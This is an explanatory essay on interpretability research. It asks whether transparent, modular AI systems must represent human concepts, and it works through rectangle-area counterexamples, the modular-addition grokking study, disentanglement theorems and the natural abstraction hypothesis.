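# Does a transparent, modular AI system represent human concepts, and can interpretability tell?

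## What do "transparent", "modular" and "represents a human concept" mean?

Interpretability research tries to work out what an AI system has learned and why it behaves as it does, usually by looking inside it. Transparency and modularity seem to make this easier. A system is transparent to a given person if that person can inspect and follow its internal workings. A modular system consists of parts that do distinct jobs and interact through limited connections. Human concepts are shared ways of sorting or thinking about things, such as "pedestrian" or "promise". Whether a transparent, modular system must contain human concepts depends a good deal on what these terms mean, and researchers use all of them in several senses.

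An image classifier, which takes in a photograph and outputs a label such as "dog", "horse" or "car", is enough to distinguish the senses of these terms. It contains a neural network, which consists of many simple units called neurons, usually arranged in layers. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a simple function of the total. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly, using many photographs that people have labelled, until the network's labels mostly match theirs. Nobody specifies during training what any neuron is for.

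A network's activations for a photograph are the numbers its neurons output. If a layer has a thousand neurons, its activations are a list of a thousand numbers, or equivalently a point in a thousand-dimensional space. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give the usual picture of a classifier, in which early layers may come to respond to edges and later ones to parts of objects and larger structures in the scene. Machine-learning researchers often call any such activation a "representation". Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, points out that philosophers of cognitive science use the word more strictly, for an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses as information about it, and that can be wrong. This stricter sense is the one that matters for human concepts.

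### Transparent to whom?

In its weakest sense, transparency means access. An engineer who has the classifier's files can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare this to a neuroscience that could record and alter every cell in a brain with unlimited precision. People who study artificial networks already have this access, limited only by computing power. But Geiger and his co-authors note that many writers over the decades have argued that even such a neuroscience would still be far from a good explanation of thought.

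A further step is to understand each part. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, called this decomposability, meaning that every input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. A decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, can have this property if each question is in plain words. The classifier would have it if someone could say what each neuron, or each group of neurons, responds to and contributes. Such explanations can be fragile because the explanation of one part can depend on the other parts. Lipton's example is a model that predicts flu risk from a weighted sum of facts about a patient. The weight on vaccination may come out positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age or a weak immune system.

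A person may understand every part of a model and still be unable to follow the whole. Lipton calls the ability to follow the whole simulatability. In its strict form, it requires that a person could take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) also treats simulatability as a further requirement on a model whose parts are already clear, which must be self-contained enough for a human to reason about as a whole. A decision tree with a hundred thousand plainly worded questions fails that requirement. Lipton concluded that trees, rule lists and linear models are not inherently interpretable, and that a compact neural network might be more transparent than an unwieldy version of any of them.

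(One label in this literature is a trap. By "algorithmic transparency" Lipton meant understanding the learning procedure, for instance being able to prove that training converges to a unique solution. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies the same phrase to a model whose mathematical path from input to output is open to scrutiny, which is much closer to access.)

Each of these senses is relative to a person, so calling the classifier transparent is incomplete unless we specify to whom. The engineer has access that the customer usually lacks. A vet might immediately recognise that a group of neurons responds to lameness, where the engineer sees only noise. How much of the whole a person can follow depends on their patience and memory. Lipton concedes that what counts as "reasonable" time is subjective, although the limits of human cognition restrict how much people can disagree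 about it.

### Modular wiring and modular function

"Modular" is also used loosely. Sometimes it describes wiring. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) treats a network as a graph and looks for groups of neurons that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest. Other times it describes function, meaning that the parts do separable jobs. Neuroscientists have a demanding test for this, the double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability and spares another, while damage to a second region does the reverse. In the classifier, switching off one group of neurons would ruin its performance on dogs but not on cars, and switching off another group would ruin its performance on cars but not on dogs.

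*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) shows, with a toy network on a toy task, that a network's wiring can be modular even when its parts have not specialised in different functions. The network had two halves of 100 neurons each, and each half received its own image of a handwritten digit. The network had to return one half's digit if the two digits were both odd or both even, and the other half's digit if they were not. The halves therefore needed to share only whether their digits were odd or even, and each could otherwise have specialised in recognising its own digit. Béna and Goodman varied the number of connections between the halves and scored the wiring on a standard modularity scale, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for two equal halves. Networks that scored 0.35, which looks strongly modular, could still show little or no specialisation. On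 two of the three measures used, specialisation began to rise only above 0.49, when fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained.

A network's function can also be modular when its neurons don't divide into modules. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, look for a matrix Q that turns a layer's activations h into a new list, z = Qh, with one block of entries for job A, one for job B and one for everything else. If Q only has to reorder the neurons, the two jobs use different neurons. If Q has to mix them, for example by rotation, the jobs use separate sets of directions in the activation space, and each direction may involve every neuron in the layer. An engineer who examined neurons one at a time would then wrongly conclude that the network had no modules.

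Modules can be designed or can emerge during training. Räuker, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Transparent AI*, call designed modularity "hard" when the architecture is split into explicit modules, such as separate branches, and "soft" when the modules remain connected but compete for access to information. As an example of emergent modules, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) cites vision networks that learned to recognise both faces and objects and split into two subnetworks, one for each. But ordinary training tends not to find modular solutions even when the task itself is modular, according to *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025). Some modules are partly designed and partly emergent. In *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, Rossigneux (2026)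 set up training so that groups of neurons competed for each image, but did not specify what each group should respond to. Some groups came to respond to dogs or to vehicles.

Designers can specify which human concepts a model should represent. For example, a concept bottleneck model first predicts named concepts, such as "fur", "hooves" and "wheels", and then computes its answer from those predictions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes this as a semantic constraint, in contrast to structural constraints such as modularity, which don't specify what the parts mean.

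### Reading and changing activations

When nobody has built concepts into a network, researchers have to look for them. Single neurons are poor units for this search because, as Barez and colleagues explain, one neuron often responds strongly to several things that a person would consider unrelated. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activations that someone proposes as units of representation. For example, if φ is a proposed direction for "dog" and h(x) is the list of activations for photograph x, the product φᵀh(x) roughly measures how strongly the feature is present. Barez and colleagues use "feature" only for patterns that also affect the network's behaviour, but whether a pattern does so is often disputed, so here a feature need only be proposed as a unit of representation.

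One way to find candidates is to train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder. It learns a large dictionary of features φᵢ and approximates the activations for each photograph as a combination of a few of them: h(x) ≈ Σ αᵢφᵢ, where most of the strengths αᵢ are zero. A researcher can then look at which photographs turn a feature on and give it a name such as "dog" or "snow", though the name is a hypothesis and may be wrong.

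A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a concept the researcher has already chosen. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes it as a map from the activations of one layer of a network to some property of interest. To build a probe for "dog", a researcher runs labelled photographs through the network, records a layer's activations and trains the probe to predict the label from those activations alone.

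An intervention is a deliberate change to an internal state, made to see how the output changes. The crudest kind is ablation, which removes the state. Räuker and colleagues reason that if a neuron robustly and uniquely detects dogs, removing it should worsen performance on dogs. A subtler kind overwrites a state with the value it would have had for another input. For example, a researcher can copy the supposed "dog" state from the processing of a dog picture into the processing of a horse picture and check whether the label changes. Both probes and interventions need careful scoring for their results to be informative.

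### Three grades of claim about a concept

With these tools in view, "the classifier represents the concept 'dog'" turns out to cover three claims of increasing strength.

- The information can be read out: from the activations, someone can recover whether the photograph shows a dog.
- The system uses the information: its output depends on it.
- The system uses the information as people do: it applies the concept in the same cases and draws the same inferences from it.

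The claim that a concept can be read out of a system's internal states is a weak one. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, note that on the most permissive usage, any state that depends statistically on something represents it, so a person's heart rate represents their excitement. Even the signal leaving the retina carries information about which object is in view, though only a complicated decoder could extract it. They therefore distinguish merely having information from having it in a usable format, which in practice often means that a simple linear probe can find it. But the system may not use information even when it is in a usable format. They mention a network that learned only to categorise objects, yet a linear decoder could recover each object's pose from its middle layers.

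Harding's notation helps distinguish readout from use. She splits a system S into an upstream part, which turns an input s into an activation h(s), and a downstream part, which turns h(s) into the output. A probe reads the same activation as the downstream part, but it may well detect information that the downstream part doesn't use. Showing that the downstream part uses the information therefore requires an intervention or other causal evidence.

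A network can use a state to produce a label and still lack what most people would mean by the concept. Suppose that removing a certain state stops the network from labelling dogs correctly. The state might stand for "furry animal on a lead", which works almost as well as "dog" in ordinary holiday snaps. People who have the concept apply it to a shaved dog and to a dog without a lead, but not to a cat on one. They also infer things from it, such as that the animal was once a puppy, that it may bite, and that a costume would not turn it into something else. A classifier that can only output labels cannot draw most of these inferences, so it could meet the third standard only in part. The standard is itself somewhat imprecise, since people disagree about whether wolf hybrids are dogs. A network might also make thorough use of a concept that no human has. Barez and colleagues define a concept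 as a distinct, reusable unit of information and expressly allow for ones that humans have no words for.

### Why a representation must be able to be wrong

Suppose a horse in poor light activates the same internal state that dogs do. We could say that the state represents dogs and has misfired, or that it represents "dog, or horse in poor light" and is working correctly. Correlation can't show which description is right, because the state correlates even better with the second. Landau and Keren take this puzzle from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who called it the disjunction problem. If the second kind of description were always available, no state could ever be in error, and saying what a state represents would just mean listing what activates it.

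A common solution is to say that a state represents what it has the function of tracking. In animals, evolution can give a state that function. The philosopher Nicholas Shea, whose view Landau and Keren find helpful for artificial systems, holds that learning from feedback can do so too. This account fits the classifier's output rather well. Training penalised the label "dog" on pictures of horses, so labelling the dim horse "dog" is a mistake by the standard used in training. The account applies less well to a state in the middle of the network, because nobody labelled that state and its function has to come from what later layers do with it, which is harder to establish.

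Harding has a more practical reason for including the possibility of misrepresentation among her criteria. Much of the point of explaining a system is to explain its failures, and an explanation such as "it called the horse a dog because an earlier layer registered floppy ears that were not there" makes no sense unless the system's states can be wrong. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a test for representation can do without this criterion, because representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and that tying the test to a particular task makes its verdicts less general. That may be right for representation in general, but the criterion seems indispensable for human concepts, because if we say the classifier has people's concept "dog", we accept that people's usage can show the classifier to be mistaken.

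Rival accounts can still fit the same evidence. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) raises the question of what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. A china figurine of a cat would separate the two, but only if the test included one. Identifiability is the question of whether the available data and tests single out one account of a system's internals, and sometimes more test inputs would not settle it. Geiger and colleagues describe a small circuit with four switches. On one account, an internal variable records whether switches 1 and 2 match, another records whether 3 and 4 match, and the output compares the two. On a different account, the second variable already holds the final result. A one-to-one recoding turns either account into the other, so whether the circuit has a state for "3 and 4 match" depends on which recodings we allow.

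### Having a concept and modelling what people think

People often take "Does the system represent human concepts?" to mean either "Does the system have a concept that people also have, such as pain?" or "Does the system contain an account of people, including what they believe about pain?"

The classifier could also have a second label, "in pain", trained in one of two ways. In one version, the training labels come from vets who have examined the animals. In the other, they come from passers-by who glance at the photograph and say how the animal looks to them. For a horse that hides its suffering, the first version should output "in pain" and the second "not in pain", and both would be correct by the standard of their training. The second version needs a human model, which is a part or aspect of a system that predicts what people think, want, approve or do. A human model that concerns what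 people believe, grasp or would be able to follow is a model of human understanding. A system can have either ability without the other. It might detect pain very well but contain no model of onlookers, or it might predict onlookers' judgments from the set of a horse's ears but be very poor at detecting pain.

Ordinary tests can easily fail to distinguish the two. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes finding a concept, such as "cat", from finding a proposition, such as "the cat sat on the mat", and notes that basic probing finds only concepts. A belief about pain is more complex than either, because it involves both a proposition and someone who takes it to be true. A probe that reads "pain" from the second version's activations might have found signs of pain or a prediction of what passers-by would say, and these coincide in most photographs.

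The distinction also matters for how people train systems. Process-level feedback is a training signal based on both a system's result and how the system reached it. A rater who saw that a system had chosen the label "dog" mostly because of the lead, and hardly at all because of the animal, would mark the answer down even though it was correct. Raters can judge only the steps they can follow, which is one reason researchers dispute whether a system that people can follow must contain a model of people.

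## Do transparency and modularity by themselves imply human concepts?

When people can inspect a system and its parts have clear jobs, it is natural to expect those parts to stand for things people already have in mind. The inference runs as follows:

Premise 1: A person can inspect and follow the system's internal workings.

Premise 2: The system consists of parts that do distinct jobs and interact through limited connections.

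Conclusion: The system's parts represent human concepts.

This argument is invalid because both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. One counterexample is enough to show this, and it need not be a realistic AI system.

### Finding the area of a rectangle

Suppose System A has one module that measures a rectangle's height h, another that measures its width w, and a third that multiplies the two to get the area. System B has one module that lays the two sides end to end and measures the total, s = h + w, and another that lays them side by side and measures the difference, d = h − w. Its third module computes (s² − d²)/4, which equals the area because (h + w)² − (h − w)² = 4hw. For a rectangle of height 3 and width 5, System A computes 3 × 5 = 15. System B has s = 8 and d = −2, and computes (64 − 4)/4 = 15.

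School algebra is enough to follow both systems, and in both, two modules each pass a single number to a third. But only System A has a part for height. A probe would easily find height in System B, since (s + d)/2 = 3, but System B's third module never computes it, because it squares s and d separately. If that module instead computed (s + d)/2 and (s − d)/2 and multiplied them, the system would have a state for height partway through. It would still give the same answer as before for every rectangle, so we could not tell from the outputs alone which calculation it was using.

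Interventions show how the two systems differ. If an engineer changes System A's first number from 3 to 4, the area becomes 20, as it should for a rectangle one unit taller. If she raises s by 1 in System B, the result is 19.25, the area of a 3.5 by 5.5 rectangle. To add one unit of height in System B, she has to raise both s and d by 1.

System B's s is half the perimeter, which is also a human concept, so System B's parts could be said to represent human concepts, just not the expected ones. System C avoids this objection by using different coefficients. It uses u = 0.6h + 0.8w and v = 0.8h − 0.6w, and computes the area as 0.48(u² − v²) + 0.28uv. For the same rectangle, u = 5.8, v = −0.6 and the answer is again 15. A person can check every step, but people don't think about rectangles in terms of u. We can describe u using height and width, but that doesn't make u itself a human concept.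 There are infinitely many systems like this one.

The inference from transparency and modularity to human concepts probably seems stronger than it is because familiar examples of transparent systems come with labels. *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, an online essay, discusses a well-known causal diagram in which the season affects both rain and a sprinkler, either of which can wet the pavement and make it slippery. The diagram looks easy to interpret because its variables have familiar names, but the mathematics doesn't depend on those names, and replacing them with random strings wouldn't change the model's content. The same equations could describe how temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep. A commenter objected that size still matters, because five unlabelled parameters are easier to interpret than five thousand. That seems right,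 but size affects how hard it is to find out what the parts stand for, and a small model gives no more reason to expect that they stand for human concepts.

### Changes of basis

Systems B and C describe a rectangle with a different pair of numbers from System A. This is a change of basis, and the matrix Q that Saha and colleagues look for does the same to a layer's activations. If such a matrix is invertible, the new numbers contain exactly the same information as the old ones.

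Real language models allow many such changes. Most of them are transformers, networks made of successive blocks that read from a running list of numbers and add their results to it. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) proved that one can rotate this list by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ = I, without altering the model's output for any text. One multiplies everything that enters the list by Q, and the weights W that read from it by Qᵀ. If the list was originally x, each block then receives (xQ)(QᵀW) = xW, as before. The paper used a well-chosen rotation to compress models by finding directions that could be deleted with little loss of performance.

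The proof requires that the normalising step between blocks only rescale the list. Some models also subtract the average at this step. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this subtraction singles out the direction in which all entries are equal. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid the problem by first moving the subtraction into neighbouring weights.

Suppose one number in the list tracked whether a sentence was in the past tense. After a rotation, no single number would track this, but the model would write the same text. So we can't infer from what a model does that its coordinates are readable.

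The choice of basis is not always arbitrary, because where a system applies its nonlinear operations is one guide to its own units. In the rotated transformer, the incoming weights undo the rotation before each block applies its nonlinear operation, so the neurons inside the blocks have the same activations as before. The rotation changes how the model stores information between steps, but the steps are the same. In System B, nothing undoes the mixing before the squaring, so the system calculates with sums and differences. Nothing guarantees, though, that people will recognise the units found this way.

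### What data without labels can settle

A system that learns from the world might find the natural parts by itself. Researchers who study disentanglement have examined a version of this idea. They assume that a few hidden factors z₁, …, z_d, such as an object's size and position, generate each observation x. A representation of x is disentangled if changing one factor changes only one entry in the representation. This is a form of modularity, with one entry for each factor.

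Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that observations alone cannot guarantee such a representation. Their theorem assumes at least two factors, which vary independently, so that p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). It states that there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which:

- f(z) has the same probability distribution as z, and
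- every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z (formally, ∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 almost everywhere for all i and j).

We can therefore treat f(z) as the hidden factors instead of z and generate exactly the same observations x. A representation that is perfectly disentangled with respect to z is completely entangled with respect to f(z). A learner that sees only x cannot tell which factors are the real ones.

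The sums and differences from the rectangle example are a simple case. If z₁ and z₂ are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, then (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent and follow the same curve. Locatello and his co-authors point out that the theorem also covers distributions that a rotation would change, such as uniform ones, though f then has to be more complicated. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that the result holds even with infinitely many observations, so more data would not help.

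The theorem concerns arbitrary data and a learner with no helpful preferences among solutions. Locatello and colleagues acknowledge that real data may have structure that a suitable learner could exploit. They looked for signs of this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images. On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Method and regularisation strength (how hard the method pushed for separate factors) together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. They also could not reliably pick out the good models without labels. When they chose settings that had scored well on one data set and applied them to another, using a different score, the result matched or beat a random choice only 54.9% of the time. These were mostly toy images and methods from before 2019, so the percentages may not carry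 over to newer systems, but the theorem does not depend on them.

### A network that adds by going round in circles

Trained networks can also resemble System B without anyone designing them to. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons to add numbers modulo 113. This means keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. This arithmetic is also called "modular", but that has nothing to do with modules. The network saw 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs during training and at first only memorised them. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%.

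A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was too large. The network uses a different procedure:

1. It turns each input a into positions on several circles. For each of five frequencies k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), it stores the sine and cosine of the angle wₖa, where wₖ = 2πk/113.
2. It combines the angles for a and b with the identities taught in trigonometry, such as cos(wₖ(a + b)) = cos(wₖa)cos(wₖb) − sin(wₖa)sin(wₖb).
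3. It gives each possible answer c a score, which is a weighted sum of cos(wₖ(a + b − c)) over the five frequencies. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

With a single frequency, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. At k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 gets a cosine of 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is almost a full turn of 113. At k = 35, the same wrong answer gets −0.99. With equal weights, the five cosines add up to 5 for the right answer and about 1.4 for the wrong one.

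To work this out, Nanda and his co-authors first applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. The network's internal values for the inputs 0 to 112 had no obvious order, but after the transform nearly all their weight fell on six frequencies, five of which the later parts of the network used. They then found directions in the neurons' activations that closely followed cos(wₖ(a + b)) and sin(wₖ(a + b)), as the procedure predicts. Finally, they removed any one of the five frequencies from the output scores, which made the network markedly worse, and then everything except those five, which reduced its error by 70%. When they blocked the ten directions for the five sines and five cosines, the network did worse than uniform guessing.

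The network is also largely modular. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a single frequency accounts for more than 85% of the variation in activity, and neurons that share a frequency influence the output only through the sine and cosine at that frequency. Both premises of the inference therefore hold, at least for people who have read the analysis and know some trigonometry. But the network has no module for the ordinary total or for subtracting 113, and people had to learn to think of addition as rotation to understand it. A researcher who had looked only for those two modules would have found neither and might have decided that the network was disorganized.

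The network shows that a readable, modular solution need not use the concepts people bring to the task. It isn't evidence that machines have concepts beyond human reach, since mathematicians already had the concepts of waves and rotations, which is partly why Nanda and colleagues could recognise them. The task also doesn't determine which mechanism a network learns. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes earlier work in which different training settings led networks to add by different mechanisms.

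A later case shows how much an interpretation depends on the reader's own concepts. Networks of the same kind can learn to multiply modulo 113, and earlier researchers had found that these networks used every frequency. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, traced this finding to the order in which those researchers had listed the numbers. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3 modulo 113, and multiplying two numbers adds their exponents. For instance, 9 × 81 is 3² × 3⁴, or 3⁶, which leaves a remainder of 51. With the numbers in their usual order, none of the 512 neurons had more than 85% of its activity at one frequency. When Nguyen reordered the numbers by exponent, without changing the weights, 496 neurons did. Nguyen's evidence consists of patterns in weights and activations, without the ablations that Nanda and colleagues ran, so the claim about how the network computes its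 answers is somewhat less secure.

### Tangled systems can use human concepts

Having human concepts doesn't imply being transparent and modular either. People have human concepts, yet nobody can follow the workings of their brains. A slightly modified System C provides an artificial example. Suppose it still passes on u and v, but its last module first recovers the height as 0.6u + 0.8v and the width as 0.8u − 0.6v, and then multiplies them. An engineer who inspected u and v would not see height in either, although the system later calculates with it. With thousands of quantities instead of two, every number she looked at could be a mixture of all of them.

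AlphaZero, a program that mastered chess by playing against itself, may be a real example of a system that learned human concepts even though nobody designed its network to be readable. According to Nanda and colleagues, McGrath and his co-authors found in 2021 that it picked up many human chess concepts between 10,000 and 30,000 steps into training. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, refer more cautiously to "correlates" of concepts such as king safety. Their caution seems justified, because a correlate shows that the information is present but not that the program uses it.

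The same network also seems to contain concepts that people lacked. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, extracted some of these and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four became better at solving such positions.

### Is it true by definition?

One could object that a system that is transparent *to people* must represent human concepts, because people understand its parts and can only understand them through human concepts.

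Whether transparency implies human concepts depends on what "transparent" means. The implication clearly fails if it means access to the system's internals, since an engineer can read every weight of a network and recognise nothing. It also fails for simulatability, the ability to step through the whole calculation, because a person can work through System C by hand without any idea what u might be. Decomposability is a closer case because it requires an intuitive explanation of each part. But s is not height, even though it has an intuitive explanation as "height plus width".

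The objection succeeds if transparency requires the parts to match concepts that the person already has. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defines interpretability in roughly this way. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, a model's concepts must mean what the user takes them to mean, its output must depend only on those concepts, and it must combine them in ways the user can manage. The first requirement can be tested precisely. For example, if the user judges that a change makes an object larger, the model's score for "size" must rise too. System B's first module would fail this test if someone labelled it "height", because making a rectangle slightly taller and much narrower increases its height but reduces s.

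For a human user, a system that is interpretable in this sense has human concepts by definition. But the argument is then circular, because to establish Premise 1 we would already have to know that the parts match people's concepts. Following the system's arithmetic would not show us that. Barbiero and colleagues list agreement about concepts as a separate requirement from the model being simple enough to reason about.

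On a looser version of the objection, a concept counts as human once any person has grasped it. The grandmasters' new chess concepts would then count, as would u after a few minutes with System C. This makes the conclusion nearly trivial, since it would cover anything people could ever learn to follow. Hewitt and colleagues argue that people need new words for machine concepts because the concepts are learnable but not yet shared. They concede that a long description in existing words may always be possible. This is compatible with the counterexamples, since people can describe a part in human terms even if it doesn't stand for something they already had in mind.

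### Premises that would repair the inference

The argument needs some reason for the parts to be the ones people use. There are at least three candidates.

Designers might choose a system's parts, as they did when they gave System A a module for height. Concept bottleneck models apply the same idea to learned systems. Barbiero and colleagues distinguish requirements built into a model's architecture, which hold for every input, from penalties during training, which only encourage the desired behaviour. A part named after a human concept may still not come to represent that concept.

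Training might instead reward legibility to people. It would have to reward *human* legibility specifically, because a general preference for simplicity need not produce human concepts. Nanda and colleagues penalised large weights during training, and their networks did not generalise without that penalty or something similar, but this kind of simplicity produced circles and waves. A participant in the online discussion *Insofar as you've missed reality's ontology* argues that deep learning works by giving up any guarantee that the result will be simple in terms people already use. On this view, a light push towards interpretability changes little and a hard push severely impairs the system. The participant claims that useful levels of sparsity, meaning that few connections or activations are non-zero, make training 100 to 1,000 times less efficient. Someone who had worked on one such method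 replied that this was quite pessimistic, since the team had made little effort to be efficient. Even if sparse training were efficient, the resulting network could be sparse in concepts that people don't have.

Finally, the world might favour the same concepts for any capable learner, including people, as the natural abstractions hypothesis proposes. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), an image-generating model that learned to add numbers shown as pictures also used periodic features and trigonometric identities. Quite different networks can evidently arrive at the same solution even if people don't use it, so agreement among networks doesn't show that people share their concepts. Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines surpass people at more tasks.

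## Do capable systems arrive at the same concepts as people?

If the world favours certain concepts, a capable system could develop human concepts even though nobody designed or trained it to be legible. The argument for this draws on physics and on measurements of how similar different networks are.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, set out the idea in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021). He splits it into three claims:

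- Abstractability: for most physical systems, a short summary contains everything about the system that matters far away from it.
- Human-compatibility: these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- Convergence: a wide variety of minds and learning systems will learn and use approximately the same summaries.

A gear, for instance, contains a huge number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox we only need the angle through which the gear has turned. Wentworth's main explanation for why we can ignore so much detail is chaos. When balls bounce around a box without losing energy, any small uncertainty about how they started grows until we know nothing about their individual positions and speeds. We still know only the conserved quantities, which here are the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box. The ideal gas law summarizes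 a gas by these same quantities.

These examples support abstractability more than human-compatibility. Scientists and engineers were looking for short summaries of gases and gears, so it is no surprise that their concepts fit. "Promise" and "pedestrian" did not come from that kind of search. Which information is relevant also depends on what someone wants to predict. A gear's angle is enough to predict how the gearbox will turn, but a mechanic who wants to know when the gear will crack needs the state of the metal, and a scrap dealer needs its weight. Each of these is also a short summary, so the hypothesis can allow for them, but we then need some reason to expect machines to make the kinds of predictions that people make.

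Wentworth regards the hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim. He proposed simulating realistic systems in detail, computing which information reaches their distant parts, and checking whether people recognise that information as one of their concepts. He would then train various learners on the same simulations and see whether they picked up the same information. The tools to do this did not exist when he wrote, and a later reviewer of his post asked what would count as success or failure.

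### When one agent's concept translates into another's

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, turned part of the convergence claim into a theorem. Two agents, Alice and Bob, make identical predictions about a pair of observations, X₁ and X₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. In both cases the variable must account for everything that connects the two observations. Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knows the value of Bob's variable could work out the value of hers, whatever variable Bob happens to use. She has this guarantee exactly when her variable Λ meets two conditions:

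- Mediation: given Λ, neither observation carries any further information about the other, so P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) P(X₂ | Λ).
- Redundancy: each observation is enough by itself to determine Λ, so H(Λ | X₁) = H(Λ | X₂) = 0, where H measures the remaining uncertainty.

Temperature is the standard example. In a gas at equilibrium, we can work out the temperature from either of two well-separated portions. Once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the molecules in one portion by measuring those in the other.

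The theorem holds because Bob's hidden variable must carry everything the two portions have in common, including the temperature, so it determines the temperature. Alice's variable must also be redundant, meaning it can be worked out from either portion alone. Bob could use X₁ itself as his hidden variable, because X₁ contains everything it shares with X₂. If Alice's variable could not be worked out from X₁ alone, Bob could not work it out from his. The same argument applies to X₂. Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version, in which concepts that nearly meet the conditions are nearly translatable.

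They acknowledge that a variable of this kind does not always exist. Suppose a pupil takes two short tests. General ability may explain why the marks are correlated, but neither mark determines it. Another observer could therefore predict the marks equally well with a variable that nobody could use to work out the pupil's ability. Many psychological and social concepts are probably more like ability than like temperature.

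The theorem guarantees only that someone could read Alice's concept out of Bob's variable. Bob may not use the concept, just as System B never used height even though a probe could read it out. The theorem also assumes that both agents make the same predictions. A system that predicts much better than people do meets this assumption only for the observations that people already predict as well as it does. Alien concepts seem most likely for the other observations, where the guarantee doesn't apply.

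### Would a world model divide into recognisable parts?

Thane Ruthenis reaches a similar conclusion from the need for a system's parts to communicate. In *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target*, he imagines a customer with materials and an artist who can turn them into sculptures. If only a few sculptures are possible, the customer can order one by number, as long as both always use the same numbering. If very many are possible, it is easier to describe the sculpture piece by piece, for example by giving the number of figures and the expression on each. "Expression on figure 1" must then mean the same thing in every order. Ruthenis argues that specialised modules in a network face the same problem, so training should lead them to exchange information in a stable format.

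*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (January 2023) applies this to a system's world model, the part that holds what it has learned about the world. Ruthenis argues that many other parts need to use the world model, including rules of thumb for particular situations and a general planner. Nobody can predict which facts a plan will require, so the planner needs access to every concept in a format it can use. A researcher who deciphered this format could read the whole world model, much as someone who knows a programming language can read any program written in it.

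But a stable format need not be a human one. The customer and the artist could refer to "sculpture 17" for years without an outsider knowing what it looked like. System C's modules also exchanged u and v in a stable format. Ruthenis relies on the natural abstraction hypothesis to get from consistent parts to recognisable ones, so his argument does not independently support the claim that capable systems arrive at human concepts. A commenter on the first post suggested connecting the two ideas by trying to prove that a search for sparsely connected modules would also find human concepts.

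Another commenter doubted that there would be clear modules. He had spent five years reading the source code of InnoDB, a component of the MySQL database. Almost every query relies on one function that has more than 1,500 lines and refers to hundreds of variables. He thought twenty years of optimisation had produced this because the easiest fix is usually to reuse whatever variable is at hand. The reply was that the programmers' own comments divide the function into five phases, and that its conditions combine only a handful of variables at a time. The example is limited evidence about networks, because people wrote the function and other people had to maintain it, whereas training does not have to produce something people can read.

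Ruthenis himself reports evidence against a unified world model, drawn from work with ROME, a technique for editing individual facts in a language model. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model wrote about the tower as if it stood there. But it did not mention the tower when the conversation was about Rome, which one would expect it to do if it kept its facts about Rome in one place. Edits to facts about cheese also did not carry over to particular kinds of cheese.

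He considers three explanations. Researchers may have missed an existing world model, a unified one may become useful only in more capable systems, or there may be no pressure to learn one. He favours a mixture of the first two, largely because knowledge from one area often matters in another. For instance, a system that plays chess against someone while arguing with them would benefit from knowing that a heated argument may distract the opponent.

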